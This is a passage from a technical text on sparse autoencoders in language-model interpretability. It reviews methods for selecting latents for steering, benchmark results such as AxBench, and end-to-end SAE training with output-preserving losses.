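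The estimate can also fail when several latents are ablated together, even when it works for single latents. On the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is", Guo and colleagues zeroed ten latents chosen by attribution. Their summed predicted effect was a rise of 0.316 standard deviations in the log-probability of "Italian", but it fell by 0.066. For the ten latents chosen by FDFI, the predicted rise was 0.176, but the log-probability fell by 0.142. The two latents that they also zeroed individually on this prompt had effects close to their predictions. Summing attributions leaves out interactions between latents, which accounted for most of the error in set ablations on Gemma-2-9B, the model in this example, but not on the other three models.

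## Choosing latents for steering by their effect on the output

Attribution is most accurate for small edits, but steering usually needs large ones. A more direct way to choose a latent is to amplify it during one run of the model and measure how the next-token probabilities change. Arad and colleagues turned this into a score for separating latents that promote particular output tokens from those that mainly respond to particular input tokens.

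### The input score and the output score

Both of their scores rely on the logit lens, which treats a vector from the middle of the model as if it were the final activation. A language model produces its logits by normalising the final activation and multiplying it by a matrix $W_U$ that has one column per token. For a latent, the logit lens applies the same step to the decoder direction:

$$\ell_j = W_U^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}(d_j),$$

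where LN is the normalisation. The 20 tokens with the highest values in $\ell_j$ form the latent's token list, $L_j$. This calculation requires no text, but it skips every layer between the SAE and the output.

The input score compares the list with the tokens that activate the latent. From each of 20 to 100 texts, Arad and colleagues take the token on which the latent is most active. If $T_j$ is the set of these tokens, the score is the share of them that are on the list:

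$$S_{\text{in}}=\frac{|\{t\in T_j : t\in L_j\}|}{|T_j|}.$$

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral opening "In my experience," with and without steering. The steered run raises the latent by ten times the largest latent activation on the prompt. In each run they find the highest-ranked token from the list and combine its rank $r$ with its probability $p$, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary:

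$$P=\Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p,\qquad S_{\text{out}}=P_{\text{steered}}-P_{\text{original}}.$$

In practice, the rank makes little difference to the score. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked 1,000th keeps 99.6 per cent of its probability. The probability before steering is usually close to zero on a neutral prompt, so the score is roughly the probability that steering gives to the best token on the list.

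The "primary" latent described earlier and a latent for "hair" have almost opposite scores.

| | "Primary" latent | "Hair" latent |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 8 | 22 |
| Top of the token list | forms of "primary" | forms of "hair" |
| Input score | 0.822 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.808 |

Steering with the "hair" latent at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair in a crowd. At a higher strength the model just repeated "hair", so the strength needs tuning even when a latent has a good output score.

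A latent can change the text drastically and still have an output score near zero, because the score covers only the tokens on the latent's list and the latent may promote others. This seems to be true of the "primary" latent, which made the model repeat "school" under strong steering.

### How the scores vary with depth

Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Both scores were low in the layers between.

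Few latents had both high input scores and high output scores. Those that did often promoted words that commonly appear next to their top tokens. For example, one latent's top token was "contact", but steering with it made the model write "lenses". Arad and colleagues suggest that such latents may be less suitable for steering despite their high output scores.

Part of the depth pattern may come from the logit lens. An early latent's direction passes through many more layers before it reaches the output, and those layers can change its effect in ways that the list does not predict. Cho and colleagues' ablations, described earlier, also showed that early latents can considerably disrupt later layers while hardly changing the logit of their own word.

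Arad and colleagues tested whether the output score predicts successful steering by steering the model on 50 neutral openings and counting how many tokens from the latent's list appeared in each continuation. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all latents and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Choosing random subsets of the same size did not significantly improve the average. Keeping only latents from later layers raised it to about 0.8, so depth accounts for some of the gain, but filtering by the output score still helped within those layers.

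This test is biased towards the output score because both the score and the measure of success depend on the same 20 tokens. A benchmark with its own concepts and measure of success gives better evidence.

### How much of the AxBench gain comes from filtering

Wu and colleagues published such a benchmark, AxBench, in 2025. It pairs each concept with an SAE latent, and the model has to follow ordinary instructions while the latent steers it towards the concept. A second language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero.

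SAEs did badly in the original results, scoring far below a prompt that asked the model to include the concept. Arad and colleagues repeated the SAE test on an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B and then dropped latents with low output scores. The table includes two trained alternatives. LoRA fine-tunes the model through small added weight matrices, and ReFT-r1 learns a steering direction from labelled examples.

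| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, original result | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, original result | 0.602 | 0.580 |
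| Prompting, original result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, measured against the original AxBench results. Their own scores before filtering were already 1.5 times the original at layer 20 and 2.8 times at layer 31. Filtering multiplied these scores by a further 1.9 and 1.2 respectively. At layer 31, therefore, about three-quarters of the increase from 0.140 to 0.470 did not come from choosing latents.

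Arad and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered scores differ because they sampled different instructions or because the ratings are unstable. They also used a different model as the judge.

The order of averaging may matter too. According to *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings and then averages over answers. Arad and colleagues first average each rating over a concept's five test answers and then take the harmonic mean, which gives an equal or higher score. Suppose one answer gets 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Both have a harmonic mean of zero, so their average is zero. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2, even though neither answer both expressed the concept and followed the instruction.

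The filtered and unfiltered averages also cover different concepts. Each concept has only one latent at a given layer, so dropping the latent drops the concept. If two concepts score 0.8 and 0.2, removing the second raises the average from 0.5 to 0.8 even though neither score has changed. Arad and colleagues do not report how many concepts remained at each threshold. In their experiment on random latents, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60 per cent of them.

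The filtered results therefore show that the output score can identify concepts on which SAE steering works fairly well. They don't show that SAEs are nearly as good as LoRA or ReFT-r1, because those methods were also scored on the concepts that the filter removed for SAEs. Even with the advantage of filtering, SAEs scored about half as high as prompting.

### Later tests of the output score

Filters can be compared more fairly when they keep the same share of concepts. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, did this for 500 concepts at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, applying every filter to the same steered answers. They averaged each filter's score across different shares of concepts kept. In their results, filtering by the output score did about 6 per cent worse than not filtering.

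Steering scored 23 per cent higher with the paper's own filter than with no filter. For this filter, an AI agent tests which texts activate each latent, amplifies the latent in those texts, and revises its descriptions of what activates the latent and what amplifying it does until they fit the evidence. A language model then judges from the descriptions whether the latent is likely to steer towards the intended concept. The unfiltered average was only 0.140 out of 2, so steering was still very weak with the filter.

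The descriptions also suggest why a label based on activating texts is a poor guide to a latent's effect on the output. The input and output meanings differed for 70.7 per cent of the 215 latents for which both descriptions passed the tests. The differing meanings were usually related. For example, one latent was active on tourism and promoted destinations such as Malibu. The agent found no connection for 7 per cent of the latents, including one that was active on "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst".

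Liu and colleagues do not regard their result as a refutation of Arad's. They used a smaller model, a different judge, different instructions and a different rule for choosing the steering strength. The rule mattered a good deal on Gemma-2-2B. From the same set of answers, choosing strengths by Arad's rule gave an average of 0.105, while AxBench's rule gave 0.140, although AxBench's rule has the advantage of selecting directly on the judge's ratings.

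Jørgensen and Hansen found that better labels can matter more than the output score. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for a latent that was active in many posts with the tag and few without it. They kept tags with at least 50 posts, dropped latents with an output score below 0.001, and used the 50 best matches from each site.

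On Gemma-2-9B, steering with these latents came close to the published LoRA score for several sites but remained below prompting. Removing the output-score filter made the results only modestly worse, which is surprising because the rest of the procedure relies entirely on activations. Guo and colleagues proved that recorded activations cannot determine an intervention's effect, but activations can still correlate with that effect and so be a useful guide to it.

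Some of the improvement may come from easier concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, and the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts. But SAE steering scored nearly as high as prompting on including the concept, which it had not done with the automatically written labels. Steering can therefore give poor results because a latent's effect differs from what its label predicts, and not only because the effect is small.

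Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by how well a language model could predict a latent's activations from its description. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, so the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in about 65 per cent of pairs.

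They then selected latents by how much amplifying each one changed the probabilities of the $k$ most likely next tokens:

$$C_k=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_i,\qquad \Delta C_k=C_k^{\text{steered}}-C_k^{\text{original}}.$$

One method keeps the latents for which the change in token confidence, $\Delta C_k$, is largest in absolute value. A lower $C_k$ is meant to indicate greater confidence, but this is not reliable when $k$ is above 1. If the top two token probabilities are 0.5 and 0.25, $C_2$ is 1.04. If they are 0.9 and 0.05, $C_2$ is 1.55, although the model is clearly more certain. This does not affect the ranking, which ignores whether $C_k$ rises or falls.

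This method improved steering scores by an average of 52.5 per cent over the output score. Unlike the output score, it does not depend on a token list, so it can find latents whose effects the logit lens fails to predict. However, it can't distinguish a useful change from a harmful one, since a latent that makes the model repeat nonsense may change the probabilities a lot. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by steering with several groups of high-ranking latents and keeping the best group for each SAE, so part of the selection used steering results directly. Among the latents they selected, the correlation between interpretability and steering performance disappeared.

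### GradSAE

Arad and colleagues report that computing an output score takes about six seconds per latent, which comes to more than a day for an SAE with 16,000 latents. GradSAE, the method Shu and colleagues used in the reading-comprehension test described earlier, is much faster because one backward pass covers every latent. It ranks the latents of an SAE that is already trained and, despite its name, is not a new kind of SAE.

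The ranking uses the attribution of a zero ablation with its sign reversed. Zeroing a latent adds $-z_j\,d_j$ to the activation, so if $F$ is the model's score for its answer, the estimated loss of support for the answer at one token is

$$z_j\,(d_j\cdot\nabla F)=z_j\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j},$$

which is the latent's activation times its gradient. GradSAE averages this over the tokens of the prompt and keeps only latents with a positive result, meaning those that support the answer.

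Shu and colleagues compared this ranking with one based on average activation. They used only questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, so exact match starts at 100 per cent.

| Latents set to zero | Exact match, chosen by activation | Exact match, chosen by GradSAE |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| Top 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| Top 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| Top 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |

These results are for layer 9. The gap was larger in later layers when they zeroed half as many latents as were active on the last token. At layer 31, exact match fell to 69.5 per cent with latents chosen by activation and to 6.5 per cent with latents chosen by GradSAE.

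The top halves of the activation and GradSAE rankings overlap by only 18 per cent. For two questions about the same passage, the latents selected by activation overlapped by 90 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for GradSAE. The passage makes up most of the prompt, so average activations largely reflect the passage, whereas the gradient used in GradSAE depends on the answer.

Steering was much less successful. Shu and colleagues took two questions about the same passage, zeroed the top latents for one question, and inserted the top latents and their values from the other. They counted a success if the model gave the exact answer to the question it had not been asked. GradSAE's best rate was 7.99 per cent, with ten latents, compared with 4.59 per cent for latents chosen by activation. With about 51 latents, GradSAE's rate fell to 3.39 per cent.

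An answer can therefore depend on a latent that is not enough to produce the same answer in another prompt. The inserted latents may depend on information from other latents, or from attention to particular words, that is missing from the new prompt. GradSAE also gives every inactive latent a score of zero. This is correct for ablation, but the best latent for adding a new concept may be one that the prompt has not activated. The gradient along the decoder direction is a better first estimate for that purpose, within the limits described earlier.

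### Predicting the required strength and side effects

Some methods use only the SAE's weights to try to predict how a latent will behave under steering. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured the smallest steering strength that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. It compared this strength with how crowded the latent's decoder direction was, measured by the direction's average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours.

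Latents in crowded regions generally needed less steering strength. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and −0.288 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. It disappeared at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B and was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B. A regression explained almost none of the variation in required strength, so crowding can help users rank latents but not choose a steering strength.

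Khan and colleagues propose that steering with a crowded latent also moves the activation along neighbouring decoder directions, some of which may promote refusal too. If two unit-length decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding 4 units of one moves the activation 2 units along the other. If this explanation is right, the neighbours may also have unwanted effects, but Khan and colleagues did not measure these effects.

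*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) measured the side effects of steering 300 latents from each of four models. It measured consistency, which is the average similarity between a latent's logit changes in different contexts and its mean change. It also counted the latents in a later layer that steering disturbed and divided that count by the size of the effect on the logits. In GPT-2 small, latents with more crowded decoder directions disturbed more later latents (correlation 0.466). Easily steered latents may therefore also be less precise, although nobody has tested both properties on the same latents.

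Duan trained a regression to predict these measures from the decoder geometry, how often latents are active together, and similar statistics. Duan then used it to rank held-out latents and steered with the 25 to 32 predicted to be cleanest and an equal number predicted to be messiest. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Consistency, clean / messy | Disturbed latents per unit of effect, clean / messy |
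|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538* | 3.49 / 4.01* |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803* | 0.682 / 0.707 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 / 0.214 | 0.433 / 0.450* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 / 0.212 | 0.209 / 0.281* |

The predictions improved both measures only in GPT-2 small. The most useful statistic differed between models, so a rule learned on one may not work on another. In the two larger models, even the latents predicted to be clean had low consistency, which agrees with Hoang and colleagues' finding that a latent's effects often change with context.

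### Steering with groups of neighbouring latents

Some steering methods use a hundred or more latents at once. They usually rank latents by the difference in activation between wanted and unwanted outputs, then combine the top ones into a single steering vector. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) argue that this misses useful latents because SAEs often split one concept into several similar latents, some of which rank low.

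As evidence, they kept the top 50 latents and replaced the next 50 with a random sample of those ranked 50th to 150th, repeating this 32 times. Some of the 32 sets steered better than the original top 100. This is weak evidence by itself, because the best of 32 noisy results will often beat a single result by chance.

Their method works down the ranking and adds each latent together with its most similar neighbours, reducing a neighbour's weight if the similarity is low. They tested it with four ranking methods on three tasks, including making text less toxic. On Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B, the success rate rose in all 24 combinations, but the median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points. The largest gain was from 80.8 to 85.3 per cent. On Gemma-3-12B, 11 of 12 combinations improved, again mostly by small amounts.

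The method inherits mistakes from the original ranking. For the toxicity task on Gemma-2-2B, one of the top five latents had a label about medical test results. Its nearest neighbours had labels about punctuation and the names of notable people, so adding them was unlikely to help.

### What selection cannot fix

Every method in this section chooses among latents that the SAE has already learned, so none of them could have recovered $x_2$ in the earlier two-variable example. Similarly, when a concept's latent has a low output score, the AxBench filter leaves the user with no latent for that concept.

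Combining latents only partly solves this problem. An SAE usually has far more decoder directions than the activation has entries, so some weighted sum of them can reproduce almost any steering direction. But finding the weights requires knowing the target direction, and anyone who knows it can add it to the activation without using the SAE. Steering with a sum of hundreds of latents also loses the main attraction of SAE steering, that a person can understand the unit being changed.

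Wang and colleagues conclude that closing the gap between interpretability and steering will probably require better selection or training objectives designed for practical use. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) also notes that latents trained for reconstruction are not necessarily useful for steering, but it changes how the SAE learns them.

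## Training a sparse autoencoder to preserve the model's output

In the two-variable example, an SAE with room for only one variable would keep $x_2$ if training penalised errors in the model's output rather than in the activation. In 2024, Braun and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, which they call end-to-end training because the loss compares the model's final output with and without the SAE.

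### The three losses

As in standard training, the language model's weights stay frozen. Each training step works like this:

1. Run the model on some text, recording the activation $x$ at the chosen layer and the next-token probabilities $y$.
2. Encode $x$ into latent activations $z$ and decode them into the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
3. Put $\hat{x}$ in the place of $x$, run the remaining layers, and record the new probabilities $\hat{y}$.
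4. Add the KL divergence between $\hat{y}$ and $y$ to the sparsity penalty.
5. Pass the gradient of this total back through the later layers and update only the SAE.

If the model's weights could change too, the model might adapt to the SAE, and the latents would then describe the altered model.

Braun and colleagues compared this loss with the standard one, which they call local, and with a version that has an extra term:

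$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} &= \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\phi\lVert z\rVert_1,\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} &= \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y},y)+\phi\lVert z\rVert_1,\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} &= \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y},y)+\phi\lVert z\rVert_1+\frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\big\lVert \hat{x}^{(k)}-x^{(k)}\big\rVert_2^2.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $l$ is the SAE's layer and $L$ is the number of layers. The vectors $x^{(k)}$ and $\hat{x}^{(k)}$ are the activations at a later layer $k$ in the normal run and in the run with the SAE. The constants $\phi$ and $\beta$ weight the penalties. The extra term, called downstream reconstruction, penalises the SAE for changing what later layers compute.

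Neither end-to-end loss includes the reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer, so the SAE can drop information there that the rest of the model doesn't use. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing downstream reconstruction error may lead the SAE to keep some of this information.

### The comparison on GPT-2 small

The main experiment used the residual stream at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, halfway through the model. Each SAE started with 46,080 latents and trained on 400,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. To compare the methods, Braun and colleagues picked one SAE of each type, all of which increased the model's cross-entropy by similar amounts. Cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability the model assigns to the actual next token, so a higher value means worse predictions. GPT-2 small has a cross-entropy of 3.139 without an SAE.

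| | Local | End-to-end | End-to-end with downstream reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 69.4 | 27.5 | 36.8 |
| Live latents | 26,000 | 22,000 | 15,000 |
| Increase in cross-entropy | 0.145 | 0.144 | 0.125 |
| Training time | 4 h 45 min | 11 h 20 min | 11 h 24 min |

A latent counts as live if it was active at least once on 500,000 tokens. For about the same increase in cross-entropy, the end-to-end SAE used 40 per cent as many active latents per token (L0) as the local one. At fixed L0 values from 50 to 300, both end-to-end methods raised the cross-entropy by less than 45 per cent as much as local training did. Results were similar at layers 2 and 10, and in a much smaller model trained on children's stories.

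End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training, depending on the layer. More computation alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because training the local SAE with more latents or on twice as much text made no noticeable difference.

Some of the drop from 26,000 to 15,000 live latents may come from larger updates during training rather than from a more compact description of the model. Raising the learning rate reduced the number of live latents for every type of SAE, usually with little loss in performance, and SAEs with larger gradients tended to have fewer live latents. The gradients at layer 6 were about 27 times as large with downstream reconstruction as with local training.

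### Duplicates, unused directions and random seeds

End-to-end SAEs had fewer latents with nearly the same decoder direction than local SAEs did. Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each latent's direction and its nearest neighbour in the same SAE. The average was 0.166 higher in the local SAE than in the end-to-end SAE, and 0.04 higher than in the SAE trained with downstream reconstruction. Close neighbours are a rough sign that an SAE has split one concept into several latents. In one cluster, the local SAE had separate latents for the word "by" in phrases such as "led by" and "stop by", while the latents of the SAE trained with downstream reconstruction covered a broad range of contexts.

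A split might still be useful to the model, so the unimportant direction mentioned earlier is better evidence that local training wastes capacity. Activations at layer 10 vary most in this direction. Braun and colleagues replaced the activation's component in this direction with the component from another text, at every token except the first. This changed the output by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the next 29 directions of greatest variation. Yet the local SAE had a cluster of 593 latents pointing partly away from this direction, while the SAE trained with downstream reconstruction had only two in the same region.

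The random seed mattered much more for pure end-to-end training. Two local SAEs trained from different seeds had similar decoder directions, as did two SAEs trained with downstream reconstruction. Two pure end-to-end SAEs had quite different decoder directions, although their outputs were about equally good. Many different sets of latents can therefore reproduce the model's output, and a low KL divergence isn't enough to identify which of them, if any, matches the variables the model uses.

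### The alternative-pathway objection

The main objection to end-to-end training is that the SAE may reach the right output by a route the model doesn't normally use. A small change to the two-variable example shows how. Suppose that the output is

$$F(x)=10x_2+\max(0,\,x_1-100),$$

and that $x_1$ never exceeds 10 on real text. The second term is then always zero, and the model's normal behaviour depends only on $x_2$.

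An SAE can nevertheless send all the information through the second term. Suppose its bias is $(100,0)$ and it has one latent with activation $10x_2$ and decoder direction $(1,0)$. If the model's activation is $(3,0.5)$, the reconstruction is $(105,0)$. The model outputs 5 for both, so the SAE preserves the output perfectly, but on real text the model never produces this output through the second term.

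Steering with this latent would fail, because adding 20 units of its direction to the real activation gives $(23,0.5)$ and the output stays at 5. The result of an ablation depends on the baseline. Removing the latent from the reconstruction leaves $(100,0)$ and lowers the output from 5 to 0, but subtracting the same contribution from the original activation, with the error term kept, leaves the output at 5.

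Braun and colleagues found signs that GPT-2 small computes its predictions differently when the pure end-to-end SAE is in place. The activations at every later layer were much further from their normal values than with the local SAE, although the final predictions were about equally good.

Part of this error is only a difference in scale. At layer 6, after the first token, the reconstructions from the end-to-end SAE averaged 31 per cent of the original activations' length, compared with 92 per cent for the local SAE. GPT-2 normalises the residual stream before each layer processes it, so a shorter vector in the same direction gives the next layer the same input. But the layer then adds its full-sized output to a residual stream much smaller than usual, which gives that output too much weight. When Braun and colleagues normalised the activations before comparing them, the end-to-end SAEs did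 much better, but the overall pattern remained, so scale doesn't explain the whole difference.

Downstream reconstruction is meant to address the objection that the later layers could reach the same output by a different route. In the small example, the residual stream would carry the abnormal value of 105 forward, and the extra term would penalise it at each later layer. In GPT-2 small, this term reduced the later-layer errors to almost the same level as with the local SAE, while using about half as many latents per token as the local SAE. That is good evidence against a drastically different route, but it doesn't guarantee that the route is the same. The later activations match the original model's only about as closely as they do with the local SAE, and the term weights errors in all directions equally, as the standard loss does.

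### Whether end-to-end latents have stronger effects

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found that latents from SAEs trained to preserve the output did not affect the output more strongly than latents from other SAEs. They took SAEs of all three types from layer 6 and added decoder directions to about two million activations, using the same range of lengths for each type. They chose only latents that were inactive in the text, and measured the KL divergence between the original and new predictions.

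Among SAEs with an L0 of about 30, adding pure end-to-end latents changed the output least. Small additions of downstream-reconstruction latents also had less effect than small additions of local latents, but the difference shrank as the additions grew. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that pure end-to-end directions are spread more evenly through activation space, and GPT-2 small is less sensitive to evenly distributed random directions than to directions typical of real activations.

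They point out that matching the SAEs on L0 may be unfair, since end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at the same L0. A comparison at equal performance would use a local SAE with a higher L0. Within each type, latents from SAEs with a higher L0 had weaker effects, so that comparison would probably show a smaller gap. The test also measured only the size of the change, not whether it matched what the latent seemed to represent.

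*Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence in the other direction. It measured how steeply the loss of GPT-2 small changed along the decoder directions of TopK SAEs at layer 7. The average slope was slightly higher for end-to-end latents than for standard ones, and clearly higher among latents with very close neighbours. The study sampled only 30 latents per group, and a slope predicts only the effect of small edits, so this doesn't contradict Lee and Heimersheim's finding that end-to-end latents steered more weakly under larger edits. Together, the two results give little reason to expect end-to-end training to make the average latent better for steering.

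### Goodhart's law

One objection to end-to-end training is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers had used the increase in cross-entropy to judge SAEs trained for reconstruction, and end-to-end training optimises something very close to it. Braun and colleagues reply that interpretability research should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so training should optimise for this directly.

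Preserving the model's output matters, but an SAE can do this while causing later layers to compute that output abnormally. The downstream reconstruction term is included because matching the output isn't enough. Once training has optimised the output, a low KL divergence is no longer independent evidence that the SAE found the model's own variables. Measures left out of the loss, such as stability across seeds and the effects of single latents, are more informative.

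Braun and colleagues also measured interpretability, by scoring how well automatically written labels predicted each latent's activations. SAEs with downstream reconstruction scored about the same as local SAEs at similar L0. At similar cross-entropy, they scored higher at layers 2 and 6 and about the same at layer 10. In Olmo and colleagues' study, three human raters judged end-to-end latents slightly less interpretable than those of standard TopK SAEs.

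### A short fine-tune

Standard training can save the model's activations once, shuffle them and reuse them for many SAEs. End-to-end training has to run the language model at every step, on whole passages with their tokens in order. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) estimates that this roughly quadruples the computation, and that collecting activations can take up to 48 times as much computation when training six SAEs at a middle layer.

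Karvonen's alternative is to train on reconstruction loss as usual and add the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, which is between 0.5 and 10 per cent of a typical training run. The loss in this final stage is

$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac12\Big(\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat{y},y)\Big),\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathrm{KL}(\hat{y},y)}.$$

Training recalculates $\alpha$ for each batch. If the reconstruction loss is 0.5 and the KL divergence is 0.001, then $\alpha$ is 500 and the total is still 0.5. This keeps the loss on its original scale, so an existing sparsity penalty needs little or no adjustment. The gradient computation must treat $\alpha$ as a constant. Otherwise the KL divergence would cancel out, leaving only the reconstruction loss.

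The fine-tune closed 20 to 50 per cent of the cross-entropy gap, the difference between the model's loss with the SAE and without it. On Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen compared it with using both loss terms from the start, for 500 million tokens in total. The fine-tuning approach did as well or better with 40, 80 or 160 active latents, and took about half the time. With 20 active latents it did worse, but it was still improving when training stopped.

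Unlike both of Braun's end-to-end losses, Karvonen's full end-to-end baseline includes the reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer. In the fine-tune, dropping this term and training on KL divergence alone had little effect on the final cross-entropy but made reconstruction much worse. The term may therefore help keep activations close to normal, even though it isn't needed for a good output.

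### What the cheap fixes have in common

Several other changes recovered much of the same loss.

| What training changes | Result |
|---|---|
| The whole SAE | 20–50% of the cross-entropy gap closed |
| The SAE's weights, through rank-2 updates | More than half of the gain from changing the whole SAE |
| A small linear layer or network added after the SAE | About 60% of that gain |
| The language model, through low-rank updates to all layers | Slightly less than the gain from changing the whole SAE |

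When Karvonen fine-tuned the SAE and then trained a small layer after it, the second step brought hardly any further improvement. This suggests that both methods correct the same error. The error also seems to be simple, since a rank-2 update can shift the thousands of decoder directions only within two shared dimensions. That leaves little room to replace the latents with a different set of concepts. Karvonen doesn't identify the error, but it can't just be the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes, because TopK SAEs improved too.

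Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, give even stronger evidence that a smaller gap doesn't require better latents. They froze the SAE and trained low-rank updates to the language model to bring its output with the SAE in place closer to the original output. With 15 million tokens of training, this closed 30 to 55 per cent of the gap for SAEs on three Gemma models. In these tests, they updated only the layers after the SAE, which changed the model's response to the latents but not the latents' decoder directions or the tokens on which they were active.

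Updating the single layer after the SAE gave 88 per cent of the gain from updating all the later layers. The activations also moved slightly closer to those of the original model, so the improvement didn't come from the model computing its output in a more unusual way. However, a researcher who uses this method interprets a modified model, which may not be acceptable if the original is the one in use.

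A fall in the cross-entropy gap is therefore weak evidence that training has found more causally relevant latents. The gap may have fallen only because later layers receive a vector they can process better. Some of the remaining gap could come from information that the active latents don't carry, which no small correction after the SAE could restore.

### Mixed benchmark results

Karvonen also tested the fine-tuned SAEs on SAEBench, a set of tests for how useful an SAE's latents are. Fine-tuned ReLU SAEs improved at sparse probing, which tests how well single latents track known concepts. They also improved on RAVEL, which tests whether an intervention can change one fact about a thing without changing others. But they got worse at removing spurious correlations from a classifier. Fine-tuning changed the TopK SAEs' results less, and partly in the opposite direction. They got better at removing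 spurious correlations and worse on RAVEL.

SAEs trained on both terms from the start scored notably lower on several tests, including these two interventions, even though their cross-entropy was similar. Karvonen wondered whether the cause was the lack of shuffling, which puts many related tokens in each batch. Raising the batch size from 2 to 32 passages during fine-tuning made little difference, which is weak evidence against this explanation. Alternatively, end-to-end latents may be more faithful to the model but less tidy than the benchmark's concepts. The results don't show which explanation is right.

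Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, applied the same fine-tuning to transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. They report that it can improve the model's performance with the transcoder in place. Sparse probing scores for ordinary transcoders changed little, by −0.3 to +1.7 points at the four layers tested. As in Karvonen's experiments, preserving the output better didn't reliably improve the latents by other measures.

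### Later uses and successors

The fine-tune has since become part of larger projects. Google trained a collection of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, and McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe fine-tuning a few of them this way. Their loss adds a setting $\beta$ for the relative weight of the KL divergence:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}}{1+\beta}.$$

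Setting $\beta$ to 0 gives ordinary reconstruction training, and setting it to 1 gives Karvonen's loss.

In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied an unusual SAE whose reconstructions lowered a small Llama model's cross-entropy by 0.20 when they replaced its own activations. Fine-tuning only the decoder with a KL objective reduced the KL divergence by about 80 per cent, but raised the cross-entropy to 0.07 above the original model's. The example shows the difference between predicting the text well, which cross-entropy measures, and reproducing the model's original predictions, which KL divergence measures. People often treat these goals as one, but reproducing the model's mistakes also matters for explaining it.

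A different successor preserves what someone could read from the activations, instead of the model's output. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, starts from the observation that two SAEs can have equal sparsity and equal reconstruction error but lose different information. Let the rows of $X$ be $n$ activations. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, turns any list of target values $t$ for those activations into the predictions

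$$K_X t,\qquad K_X=X(X^{\top}X+n\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}.$$

Deshpande fits one regression to the original activations and another to the reconstructions, and adds a penalty for differences between their predictions on many random targets. The reconstruction loss is still needed because rotating all the reconstructions together wouldn't change the predictions of a newly fitted regression, but would give the frozen model a different input.

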